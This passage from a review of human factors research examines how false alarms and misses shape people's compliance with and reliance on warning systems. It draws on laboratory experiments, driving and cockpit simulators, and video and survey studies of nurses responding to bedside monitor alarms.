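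One explanation for matching is that people look for a pattern in the colours, and any plausible pattern would contain both colours in roughly the right proportions. Another is that matching is a rule of thumb that comes to mind first and that people abandon if they stop to think. In an earlier experiment, Ellerby and Tunney found that the best predictor of matching was whether people had relied on intuition or worked out a strategy. Many participants reported seeing patterns that were not there, but this had no detectable link to their choices. The result favours the rule-of-thumb explanation.

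Ellerby and Tunney suggest that this heuristic comes from foraging. In a simple example, one patch of forest produces seven pieces of food a day, another produces three, and a forager can visit only one patch a day. The richer patch is the better choice on the first two days. On the third day, the forager should switch, because the poorer patch has accumulated nine pieces and the richer one has only that day's seven. If the forager can take at most ten pieces a day, the best long-run policy is matching, which here means dividing visits in a ratio of seven to three.

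In a test of this idea, 60 people made 420 choices between two simulated patches where uncollected rewards built up. People who relied on intuition and people who followed a strategy made similar choices, as expected if the intuition suits foraging, though this doesn't establish where the intuition came from. The logic fails for an alarm system whose errors are random, because ignoring five alarms does not make the sixth more likely to be true.

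Manzey and colleagues think the mixers were reluctant to ignore warnings, and answered some alarms as a compromise between respecting the warnings and getting on with the other task. This explanation is specific to alarms, and it would explain why people answer more of them than matching predicts. A heuristic or a search for patterns should produce errors in both directions. Careless responding would pull everyone's response rate towards 50%, which could account for the excess at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3 but not at 0.7, where the mixers averaged 84%.

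Some students may also have considered a missed fault worse than the scoring implied. At a PPV of 0.3, answering every alarm is the best policy for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless response. This could explain the few who answered nearly every alarm at low PPVs, but not the mixers, who would still have done better by sticking to one policy.

If matching is a hasty habit, training and time to think should reduce it. But when the PPV is low and a miss seems no worse than a false alarm, people who stop matching will start ignoring every alarm, so an employer who wants staff to answer alarms may be better off if they keep matching.

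### When stopping costs time

Choosing "stop" for a picture of a railway crossing takes no longer than choosing "proceed", so Gil and colleagues had 25 employees of the same centre drive through a simulated course with 24 crossings, once at each of three PPVs. Before each drive, a session with pictures showed them roughly how reliable the warnings would be. They could earn gift certificates worth up to $75 for driving quickly, and they could steer around a lowered gate.

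When the warning was false, drivers went around the gate or left before it rose 91% of the time at a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.40, 80% at 0.60 and 66% at 0.83. When a train was coming, the figures were 74%, 71% and 71%, with no significant difference. These include drivers who waited for the train to pass and then left too early. The share who crossed in front of the train, the most dangerous behaviour, was 37%, 29% and 36%. A higher PPV therefore made drivers more patient when there was no train, but did not reduce crossings in front of a train.

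The prize for speed probably had more influence than the PPV. In the picture task before each drive, the same people had leaned towards stopping, but in the simulator they leaned towards proceeding at all three PPVs. Proceeding gained them little, since the course took about 22 minutes on average whatever the PPV. The experiment was also a rather weak test of the PPV because each course had few warnings. On the 0.40 course the first six were all false, so drivers were well over halfway before they met a true one.

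Gil and colleagues also describe a 1999 simulator study in which Chugh and Caird tested an in-car display that warned of crossings and trains. The display was perfectly reliable at first, then either 83% or 50% reliable, then perfect again. Drivers responded more slowly after false alarms. Once the display was perfect again, drivers in the 83% group responded as quickly as they had at first, but those in the 50% group did not. Both groups said they trusted the display again, so a questionnaire alone would have missed this difference.

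### What short, low-stakes studies cannot show

The students in the chemical plant experiment could answer an alarm with a couple of clicks. Manzey and colleagues note that a real response usually takes much more work, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily people comply when most alarms are true. But students lost two points for missing a fault, the same as for a false alarm, which may exaggerate how readily people ignore alarms. For a nurse, a response takes longer and a miss can be fatal. These biases work in opposite directions, and the experiment can't be used to tell which is larger.

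These experiments also did not test PPVs as low as those common in practice. The lowest was 0.1, ten times the share of actionable alarms on the Philadelphia ward. Testing how people respond to alarms that are so rarely actionable would take thousands of alarms per person. The two blocks in the chemical plant experiment lasted about 13 minutes each, which is too short to show how people respond over a night shift or a year. Responses were still becoming more extreme when that experiment ended.

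The students also saw the detector's record in a table, which a nurse or a guard seldom does. The experiments therefore reveal much more about how people respond to a known PPV than about how they estimate an unknown one.

With 10 to 12 students at each PPV, one person more or less changes a group's percentages by eight to ten points, so the exact split between strategies is uncertain. Each student worked alone with a single type of alarm, and had no supervisor, no patient and no rule that required a response. The students had only a red or green light to base their decisions on, whereas many people at work can check other information before they decide.

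## Laboratory experiments on checking an alarm, workload and missed events

When people can check an alarm against other evidence, they ignore far fewer alarms, even if nearly all are false. Manzey and colleagues found this in three further experiments with their simulated chemical plant, but some students went back to ignoring alarms when they had more work to do. Other researchers have used similar tasks to test whether false alarms also make people distrust a system while it is silent. Their results differ, partly because they compared very different alarm systems.

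### Checking instead of ignoring

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students ordered chemicals and responded to a detector of faulty containers, as in the first. This time they could also open a menu, select the container and, after two seconds, see an image that always showed whether the product was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, and students could not order chemicals during it. The PPV again ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, with 16 students at each value.

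Students at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3 checked almost all alarms. None of the 32 students in those two groups ignored nearly all alarms, and only two ignored more than half in the second block. When students had no way to check, 12 of 23 at the same PPVs had ignored nearly all alarms. The researchers had expected students to ignore most alarms at 0.1 and to check most often at 0.5, where they would be least sure whether an alarm was true. At 0.9, as expected, students answered most alarms without checking.

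When only 10% of alarms were true (a PPV of 0.1), 98% of students' decisions about alarms were correct. Ignoring every alarm would have been correct 90% of the time, but it would have missed every fault the detector found. Students made more mistakes at higher PPVs, with 82% of decisions correct at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. Answering every alarm at 0.9 would have been correct 90% of the time, so students must have ignored some true alarms.

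An earlier experiment by Bustamante (2005) also found a benefit from checking. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, people whose alarms were true 18% of the time (a PPV of 0.18) were better at telling true alarms from false ones when they had information about whether each alarm was valid.

Checking took time away from the other task. At PPVs up to 0.5, students placed about 61 chemical orders per block, 19% fewer than the 75 or so in the first experiment. This was because they no longer saved time by ignoring alarms.

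The check in this experiment also removed all uncertainty. A nurse who looks at a patient, or an analyst who reads a network log, may still be unsure afterwards. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people will use it this way.

### Avoiding misses more than needless responses

The experiment penalised missing a fault and reworking a good container equally. At a PPV of 0.1, students usually checked an alarm rather than ignore it and take a 10% chance of missing a fault, but they usually answered without checking when the PPV was 0.9, despite the same 10% chance of reworking a good container.

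The points students could earn do not explain the difference. Correcting a wrong decision was worth four points, because it turned a loss of two into a gain of two. At a PPV of 0.1 or 0.9, one check in ten would correct a decision, so a check was worth 0.4 points on average. A chemical order earned 1.5 points, and at the pace of the first experiment, eight seconds of ordering earned a little over one point. By this rough calculation, checking gained points at a PPV of 0.5, roughly broke even at 0.3 and 0.7, and lost points at 0.1 and 0.9. Students therefore checked too much at 0.1, as the researchers concluded, but their checking at 0.3 was reasonable.

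Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. Students may have considered a miss worse than the scoring implied, especially since they were playing plant operators. Or people may find it easier to accept a mistake made by following a system than one made by ignoring it.

The students' responses to green lights favour the first explanation. When the NPV fell from 98% to 93%, the share of green lights that students checked rose from zero to about 40%. Letting a container pass on a green light means following the system, so the second explanation predicts that students would accept this small risk. They did not, although they readily accepted a larger risk of a needless response.

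### Longer checks and heavier workloads

In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect both the temperature and the pressure of a container, which lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often than students in the second experiment, but the pattern across PPVs was the same. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. Students who skipped a check could have earned about two points by ordering in that time, so to maximize their points they should have stopped checking at every PPV except perhaps 0.5.

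In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had a third task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each exchange took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. At a PPV of 0.1, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7 and 0.9, they answered most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

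As in the first experiment, students with a PPV of 0.1 received the fewest alarms but ignored the most, so the extra work did not simply leave students unable to keep up. Students who were short of time seem to have stopped checking where a check was least likely to change their decision, which for a PPV of 0.1 meant ignoring alarms. Overload and learned discounting together produced this result.

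Earlier studies are consistent with this. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss and Dunn (2000) found that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect when many alarms were false. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) and McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) found that busier people complied more with aids that were right 60% to 70% of the time. These findings are compatible if busy people check alerts less and act on their general opinion of the system.

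The chemical plant evidence on workload comes from comparing separate experiments, each with only 10 to 16 students per PPV. The difference at a PPV of 0.1 was large enough to show up despite these limits, but three people out of 12 gives only a very rough estimate of how many would ignore nearly all alarms.

Manzey and colleagues recommend making alarms easy to check and keeping workloads moderate. Where no check is possible and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, they recommend requiring staff to respond to every alarm, as is usual for collision warnings in airliners.

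### Whether false alarms make people distrust silence

Meyer holds that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. This assumes that people judge alarms by how often they are false and, separately, judge silence by how often the system misses a danger. If a system never misses a danger, its silence can be trusted completely, however many false alarms it gives.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while checking whether a deliberately hard-to-read gauge was outside a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. Half of the 80 test trials contained a failure. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid that announced failures aloud, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these gave 32 false alarms and no misses,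 and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues compared how well students tracked the target before any alarm or failure. The false-alarm-prone aid announced every failure, so students using it had no reason to watch the gauge during that time. Yet their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid and no more than 131 for those with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but the false-alarm group tracked clearly worse than the group with a perfect aid.

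False alarms also reduced compliance, while misses had no detectable effect on it. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid and 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone aid. Students without an aid noticed failures in 0.91 seconds on average and were more accurate than the false-alarm group. The false-alarm-prone aid was therefore worse than no aid, even though it never missed a failure.

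Students with the false-alarm-prone aid may have tracked poorly because they were reading the gauge early to prepare for an alarm, rather than because they distrusted silence. The aid gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but note that these students were slower to respond once the alarm sounded. They also suggest that frequent alarms disrupted the tracking, or that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system.

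Later work found similar effects in other tasks. Manzey and colleagues cite *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (Rice, 2009) as further evidence that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. Even so, people may have more than one level of trust in a system. In *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009), participants looked for enemy targets in images after an aid gave its recommendation. Rice and Hunt compared four models of trust and concluded that only a model with multiple processes fitted the results.

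Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used less extreme aids than the earlier experiments. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red light for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". For two groups, the PPV was 90% and the NPV was 75% or 95%. For the other two, the NPV was 90% and the PPV was 75% or 95%. The researchers measured how much each light changed students' willingness to report a threat, compared with trials that had no light.

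Compliance was about the same whether the NPV was 75% or 95%. But when the PPV was 75%, green lights had no measurable influence, even though 90% of them were correct, while at a PPV of 95% students did take them into account. Both lights were equally visible, and students learned after every image whether they had been right, so the result cannot be due simply to false alarms being easier to notice than misses.

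Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of confidence in a system first makes them less willing to do nothing when it is silent. One of those colleagues, Meyer, had proposed that this reliance on silence was independent of compliance with alarms. The same group studied the question again in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), which Wiczorek and Meyer count among the studies in which false alarms reduced both.

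The perceived stakes also affect how often people check. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 72 students a similar search task, but let them look at an image again for three seconds. Students lost two points for looking again and ten for a wrong answer. Half were told they were screening for cancer, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue. When the aid had a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 80%, students in the cancer version often looked again after both kinds of signal, while those in the tissue version did so much less. The difference came from the description, because the images, penalties and accuracy of the aid were the same in both versions.

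Students also looked again more often after a "no target" signal than after a "target" one when both were right 80% of the time. Fear of missing a target could explain this, and so could the task itself, since a student who doesn't find a 3 in a blurred image may have overlooked it. The same difference appeared in the tissue version, where neither kind of error was supposed to be worse than the other.

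### A cockpit display that worked better with more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found an advantage for the system with more false alarms. Student pilots did a joystick task that resembled flying while watching a display of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and if it was going to come too close, the pilot had to click on it to change its course. An imperfect alert warned of these conflicts with a voice or a coloured border around the display.

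One group of 12 pilots used an alert with 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. Another 12 used an alert with a lower threshold, which had 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The second group had less tracking error (245 compared with 274) and were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89). They responded about a second more slowly when the tracking task was easy, a mild cry-wolf effect, but the difference was not significant overall.

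Wickens and Colcombe call the first alert "miss-prone", although it produced as many false alarms as misses. Their two alerts differed less from each other than the aids in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues did, as the table shows. Most of the percentages can be calculated from the counts in the papers.

| Experiment | System | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | False-alarm-prone | 56% | 100% |
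| Dixon and colleagues | Miss-prone | 100% | 56% |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | Lower PPV | 75% | 90% |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | Higher PPV | 95% | 90% |
| Wickens and Colcombe | More false alarms | about 70% | over 80% |
| Wickens and Colcombe | Balanced | 78% | 71% |

Lowering the cockpit alert's threshold removed more than half of its misses and reduced its positive predictive value (PPV) by only about eight percentage points. Most alarms remained true because about half of all cases were conflicts, a much higher proportion than for rare dangers. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems with a PPV well below 50%. The cockpit experiment therefore does not contradict the finding that a large number of false alarms can do more harm than misses.

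It is also unclear why the pilots did so much better. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave conflicts time to become more obvious, but the delay appeared only in some conditions, and they call the improvement partly unexplained. The two groups were also in separate experiments, so some of the difference could come from the pilots.

Another explanation is that pilots with the lower threshold trusted the alert when it was silent and had more attention left for flying. They did take 1.3 seconds longer to notice conflicts that the simpler, two-level version of the alert had missed. This result comes from Colcombe's 2006 dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, which describes the experiments in more detail. But eye tracking showed no difference in how long the two groups looked at each display, and Colcombe concludes that the extra attention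 was mental, not visual. The dissertation's abstract states that more false alarms made tracking worse, but the result in the body is the reverse.

### What missed events cost

Misses take up attention because people have to watch for dangers the system may miss. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, measured this with 65 students who monitored engine gauges while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarm. The others had alarms that never went off falsely but caught only 69%, 75%, 88% or 94% of failures. In every group with an alarm, the student and the system together caught more failures than students did without one. But students whose alarm caught only 69% of failures had to put more effort into watching the gauges, and they did worse on one of their other tasks.

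Eye movements in an earlier experiment also showed this problem. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested aids for monitoring the systems of a simulated drone. Onnasch and colleagues report that participants with a 60% reliable, miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than those with no aid, but were still worse at detecting failures. Dixon and colleagues report that false alarms also drew attention to the gauges. Either kind of error can leave people doing the monitoring that the system was meant to do for them.

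Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 22 studies and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. This threshold can't be used to judge systems that look for rare dangers, because if 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, a system that never gives an alarm is right 99.99% of the time.

In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), described by Onnasch and colleagues, people did a flight task over three sessions of about 100 minutes each, with alarms that were 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable the alarm, the fewer of its misses people noticed, and the longer they took to notice them. Practice did not help. This need not make the system less safe overall, because a more reliable alarm leaves fewer misses to notice. The review by Wickens and Dixon found that people and systems together detected more when the system was more reliable.

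Most of this research used gauges or images that were hard to read. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) questions whether the results apply when people can easily see every object and every mistake the AI makes. It cites an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues (2006) in which misses and false alarms on easy cases reduced trust by similar amounts. It also cites Müller and colleagues (2024), who found that in a hard fault-detection task, an AI aid did more harm when it missed a fault and highlighted a sound area at the same time than when it made the two errors separately.

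Someone watching a railway track can see a person the AI failed to mark. But reviewers who see only the cases a system flags never see its misses, so false alarms are the only errors they can use to judge it.

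## Observation of nurses and bedside monitor alarms

Researchers who filmed nurses at work recorded long delays in answering alarms, but staff responded quickly to the few that mattered. It is still unclear whether a run of useless alarms slows nurses' responses over the next hour or two. A team at one children's hospital found this effect in 2015 but not in a larger study in 2017.

### How many alarms need action

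*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) collected 24 observational studies from 1980 to early 2015 on bedside monitors. The review defined an actionable alarm as one that warranted special attention or treatment.

| Setting | Share of alarms that were actionable |
|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | under 1% to 26% |
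| Adult wards | 20% to 36% |
| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% |
| Children's ward (one study) | 1% |

Alarms on adult wards look more useful than those in intensive care partly because the researchers counted different types of alarm. The figure of under 1%, from Drew, Harris and colleagues' *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), covers only alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. The 36% figure, from Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013), covers only low-oxygen alarms on a ward where each patient set one off about every two hours. The children in Bonafide and colleagues' 2015 video study averaged 24 alarms an hour.

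Paine and colleagues rated the studies' quality as generally low. Often a single person decided whether an alarm was actionable, and nobody tested whether a second person would agree. Only four of the 24 studies met the review's criteria for a lower risk of bias.

More recent counts are no lower. *Thinking Aloud* (2019), an editorial in the *Journal of Hospital Medicine*, reports 42 to 155 alarms a day for each monitored child on general wards, with 1% or fewer actionable. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites up to 1,503 alarms a day for an adult in intensive care and reports that over 80% of alarms are nonactionable.

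Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The two larger departments averaged one every 30 seconds. About 86% of the alarms were technical, meaning the monitor could not read a vital sign, usually because of a presumed sensor fault such as a loose electrode. A technical alarm doesn't mean the patient is in danger, but staff can't safely ignore it, because a monitor with a loose electrode may stay silent when the patient's heart fails.

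### Slower responses after many useless alarms

Only two of the studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed tested whether nurses respond more slowly when they get more alarms. One was the 2015 study by Bonafide and colleagues, which covered an intensive care unit and the general ward at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

The team filmed 36 nurses in 40 sessions, for a total of 210 hours. Reviewers then judged whether each alarm was valid and actionable, and measured how long the nurse took to respond. According to ECRI, they counted an alarm as clinically relevant if it warranted treatment or a consultation, even if staff had misread it or not responded.

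In intensive care, 12.9% of alarms were actionable. Nurses' modelled response time there was 2.8 minutes when they had received fewer than 30 nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, and 8.5 minutes when they had received 80 or more. On the ward, the corresponding times were 7.7 and 15.6 minutes.

Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but the pattern could also occur without it, and the analysis did not adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were. Busy nurses tend to receive more alarms. Moving or treating a child can set off alarms, and a nurse who is treating one child can't go to another. Slow responses could also add to the count of nonactionable alarms, because a monitor may alarm repeatedly until someone fixes a slipped sensor.

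The other study, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, took place on a ward for adults recovering from surgery. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The number of *false* alarms had no detectable effect on response time. These results fit overload or habituation better than the cry-wolf effect.

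An earlier study in a cardiac unit (Billinghurst et al., 2003) did link slower responses to a smaller share of valid alarms. But the slower nurses also had sicker patients, so either factor could have slowed their responses.

### A larger study that did not find the effect

Bonafide and colleagues then filmed only the ward, for much longer. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The team placed small cameras around the patient's room and at the central monitoring station, which gave five to seven views, and recorded for about six hours at a time. They counted a response when a member of the clinical staff entered the room or looked at the central monitor. Looking at the monitor is a cross-check, so a nurse who did only that had still responded.

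The study produced 551 hours of usable video of 100 patients and 38 nurses. The monitors gave 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or about 1 in 235.

The researchers analysed response times for alarms that occurred while the nurse was out of the room. Their statistical model estimated how much each factor stretched or shrank the response time, with the other factors held constant. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes. The table gives the estimates for the factors that made a difference.

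| Factor | Minutes if so | Minutes if not |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a potentially lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| The nurse had one patient, not several | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| The patient was on the complex care service | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| An earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| No family member was in the room | 6.3 | 11.7 |

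Responses also slowed with each hour of a nurse's shift. But the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, which had seemed important in 2015, made no detectable difference.

Adjusting for other factors may explain the change. If nurses with more patients receive more alarms and also respond later, a model that includes the number of patients will attribute the delay to workload. The larger study did not include intensive care, though, so it can't explain why response times there tripled in 2015.

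The study also could not rule out a cry-wolf effect that builds up slowly. Nurses who have worked on the ward for years have heard thousands of useless alarms, and another 50 in two hours may not lower their trust any further. If distrust builds up over months, experienced nurses should respond more slowly than new ones, and nurses with at least a year's experience did take twice as long to respond as newer ones. But experienced nurses may also be better at judging which alarms can wait, or may be busy helping their colleagues.

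Johansson and colleagues measured how long staff in the Swedish emergency departments took to confirm each alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for severe alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for less severe ones. Staff took one second longer to confirm a severe alarm for every 128 additional alarms an hour, and one second longer to confirm a less severe alarm for about every five additional alarms an hour.

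Technical alarms in these departments ranged from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. The study estimated that 250 more alarms an hour would increase the median response time by about two seconds for severe alarms and 52 seconds for less severe ones. Staff under pressure therefore seem to have responded almost as quickly to the alarms that looked most urgent and let the others wait. As in Philadelphia in 2015, busy hours bring more work as well as more alarms, so the alarms may not have caused the delay. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were true.

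### Whether nurses can tell which alarms matter

Although the median response time was 10.4 minutes, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average. It suggests that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. In the paper, as Healio quotes it, Bonafide and colleagues propose that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to signal a life-threatening condition.

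Most of the factors in the table fit this idea. A child who has complex medical problems, or who has already needed help that day, is more likely to need help. Parents in the room can call for help if something looks wrong. A nurse can use such information to divide the alarms into groups with different chances of being true, which students in the chemical plant experiment could not do without a check. The number of patients is different, because it affects how much a trip to the bedside disrupts the nurse's other work but is not evidence of whether the alarm is true.

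Nurses may also have been close by for reasons unrelated to predicting alarms. If they spend more time near a child who looks unwell, they will reach that child quickly after any alarm, including a false one. Comparing actionable and nonactionable alarms from the same child in the same hour would help separate skill at judging alarms from knowledge of the patient.

The definition of an actionable alarm could also make nurses seem more responsive than they were. MacMurchy and colleagues counted a valid alarm as actionable if it led to an observed treatment or bedside consultation. Suppose a child's oxygen level drops for 40 seconds. If a nurse arrives after 20 seconds and gives oxygen, the alarm is actionable and the response was fast. If nobody comes and the child recovers, reviewers may well classify the same alarm as nonactionable. They could still count an unwitnessed event, such as a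 long period of low oxygen, as actionable if they thought it had warranted treatment. This reduces the bias but probably doesn't remove it.

Two reviewers separately judged whether 883 alarms were actionable and agreed on all but three (99.7%). This agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because at the study's overall rate only about four of the 883 alarms would have been actionable. Two people who called every alarm nonactionable without watching the video would have agreed 100% of the time.

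Fifty alarms are also too few to rule out dangerous delays. Even if nurses had responded promptly to all 50, they could still be slow to respond to as many as about 6% of actionable alarms overall. The uncertainty is larger than that because some of the 50 probably came from the same children, and some may have sounded while the nurse was already in the room. An average of under a minute could also include one or two long delays. Delayed responses can be fatal, and *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related deaths, but a few hundred hours of video are unlikely to include such a death.

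Collecting many more cases this way would take a lot of time. The three main team members spent about 3,370 hours on the study, or 67 hours for each actionable alarm. The nurses also knew they were on camera. All but one said afterwards that taking part had not affected their work, though they may not have noticed small changes in how quickly they responded.

### Alarms that stop before a nurse arrives

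Many alarms last only a few seconds, so a nurse who waits may find that the problem has gone. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied how nurses responded to alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where each baby had a private room. Nurses carried handheld devices that received every critical alarm. For ten babies, a camera above the monitor photographed the door every five seconds, and the researchers checked whether a nurse came in within 90 seconds of each alarm.

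Cameras recorded 5,451 critical alarms. For a typical baby, a nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one entered within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms. The median response time was 55 seconds, but this covers only responses within 90 seconds, so it can't be compared with the 10.4 minutes in Philadelphia.

Low oxygen was the most common reason for an alarm, and the median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds. Alarms for a slow heartbeat lasted 6 seconds. Most alarms had therefore ended before a nurse could reach the room. The odds that a nurse would come rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Waiting may help nurses judge whether an alarm is real, since an alarm that continues is better evidence of trouble than one that has just started.

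Waiting is risky for very premature babies. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking episodes of low oxygen longer than 60 seconds to death and disability in babies born at 27 weeks or earlier, and half of the babies in their study were born at about 27 weeks or earlier. They did not measure whether waiting harmed any of the babies.

After accounting for the type and length of the alarm, the researchers also found that nurses responded faster to unstable babies, such as those with blood infections, and more slowly to babies with chronic lung disease. The baby with the most alarms, 1,573, had chronic lung disease and received by far the slowest responses. But the baby with the second most, 1,284, received faster responses than several babies with a few hundred. With only ten babies, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that nurses were responding to what they knew about the baby and not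 just to the number of alarms.

The odds that a nurse would come were about a third as high for a ventilator alarm as for a low-oxygen alarm. This is harder to explain as good judgement, because the ventilator alarms included ones for disconnected tubing and problems with the breathing tube.

### How nurses explain their decisions

For *Thinking Aloud*, Schondelmeyer and colleagues followed nine nurses on a children's ward and asked them to voice their thoughts about alarms. The nurses commented on 207 alarms, most of which sounded while they were already in the room. They heard 45 from elsewhere and went to the patient for 15 of those, saying afterwards that five of the visits had been necessary. When they stayed away, they usually explained that they had recently checked the child, or that family or other staff were in the room.

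This is direct evidence that nurses often have a reason for not responding. It is much weaker evidence about alarms that nurses fail to notice, because they make no decision about those alarms that they could explain. The 207 alarms were only about a third of those that sounded during the observations. Some of the rest may have been out of earshot, and habituation may have kept nurses from noticing others. *Thinking Aloud* points out that asking nurses for reasons may have led them to make more careful judgements than the quick, intuitive ones they normally make.

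The editorial questions whether parents should be part of the safety system without knowing it. A nurse may stay away because a parent is watching, while the parent assumes that a nurse is watching the monitor. Johansson and colleagues found similar confusion among staff. Almost all 20 people they interviewed in the Swedish emergency departments thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and one physician described alarms that kept sounding because everyone present thought someone else was responsible for them.

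Intensive care nurses in Taiwan described taking an alarm's persistence as evidence of a real problem, much as the Dutch nurses seemed to. Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 of them for *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*. One said she might ignore an alarm that rang too often and widen its limits later, but if it kept ringing even with the new limits, something might be wrong with the patient. Nurses said they rushed to red alarms, which signal an emergency. They also described learning to set wider limits for stable patients, so new nurses may face more useless alarms than experienced ones.

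Observers who don't know the nurse's reasons can classify the same behaviour very differently. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before they received a manual on alarm management. Ineffective responses included silencing, delaying, ignoring and switching off alarms without looking into the cause. Under such a definition, a nurse who correctly ignores an alarm because she has just examined the patient may still be counted as responding ineffectively.

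### What questionnaires can measure

Questionnaires can record whether nurses feel strained, distrust their monitors or say they ignore alarms. These answers matter even if nurses respond no more slowly, because noise and interruptions still affect them. Johansson and colleagues interviewed staff who described mental exhaustion and constant interruptions, and one compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf. However, records from the same departments showed hardly any slowing in responses to severe alarms.

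Questionnaires about how overwhelmed nurses feel can also fail to reveal how rarely they go to the patient when an alarm sounds. In the Dutch newborn unit, Joshi and colleagues gave 62 nurses a 50-question survey, and 56 replied. On the whole, they did not think they received more alarms than they could handle, and most considered critical alarms clinically relevant. Yet the cameras showed that when a critical alarm sounded while nurses were out of the room, they came within 90 seconds only about a quarter of the time. The two results are compatible, because nurses also said that they looked at their handheld devices straight away and used other information to decide whether to go.

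About 23% of the nurses said they went to the room immediately when a critical alarm sounded. This figure is not directly comparable with the 26% from the cameras, because it is a share of nurses and the camera figure is a share of alarms. The cameras might record much the same total whether 23% of nurses always went at once and the rest never did, or every nurse went at once about a quarter of the time. The questionnaires were anonymous, so the researchers could not compare each nurse's answers with their behaviour.

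A substantial number of the Dutch nurses said they tended to respond faster when parents were in the room, whereas cameras in Philadelphia recorded slower responses when family was present. The Dutch nurses may have misjudged their own behaviour, or the two units may differ. The cameras in the Dutch unit recorded whether a parent was there, but the researchers did not include this in their analysis of response times.

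Nurses may report their colleagues' lapses more readily than their own. In *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, 22 nurses from a cardiac intensive care unit added written comments to a survey. Twelve complained of frequent, distracting false alarms, and five described a tendency to ignore alarms. One of the five reported seeing several colleagues sit at the nursing desk without responding. Such comments can alert a hospital to a problem but can't show how common it is, because nurses with complaints are more likely to comment.

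The same bias can affect whole surveys. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026) reports a survey of nursing staff in São Paulo in which 92 of the 200 invited replied. The survey would understate the strain on the unit if the busiest staff had no time to reply, or overstate it if those most annoyed by alarms were the most eager to reply.

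## Records of how controllers and pilots respond to alerts

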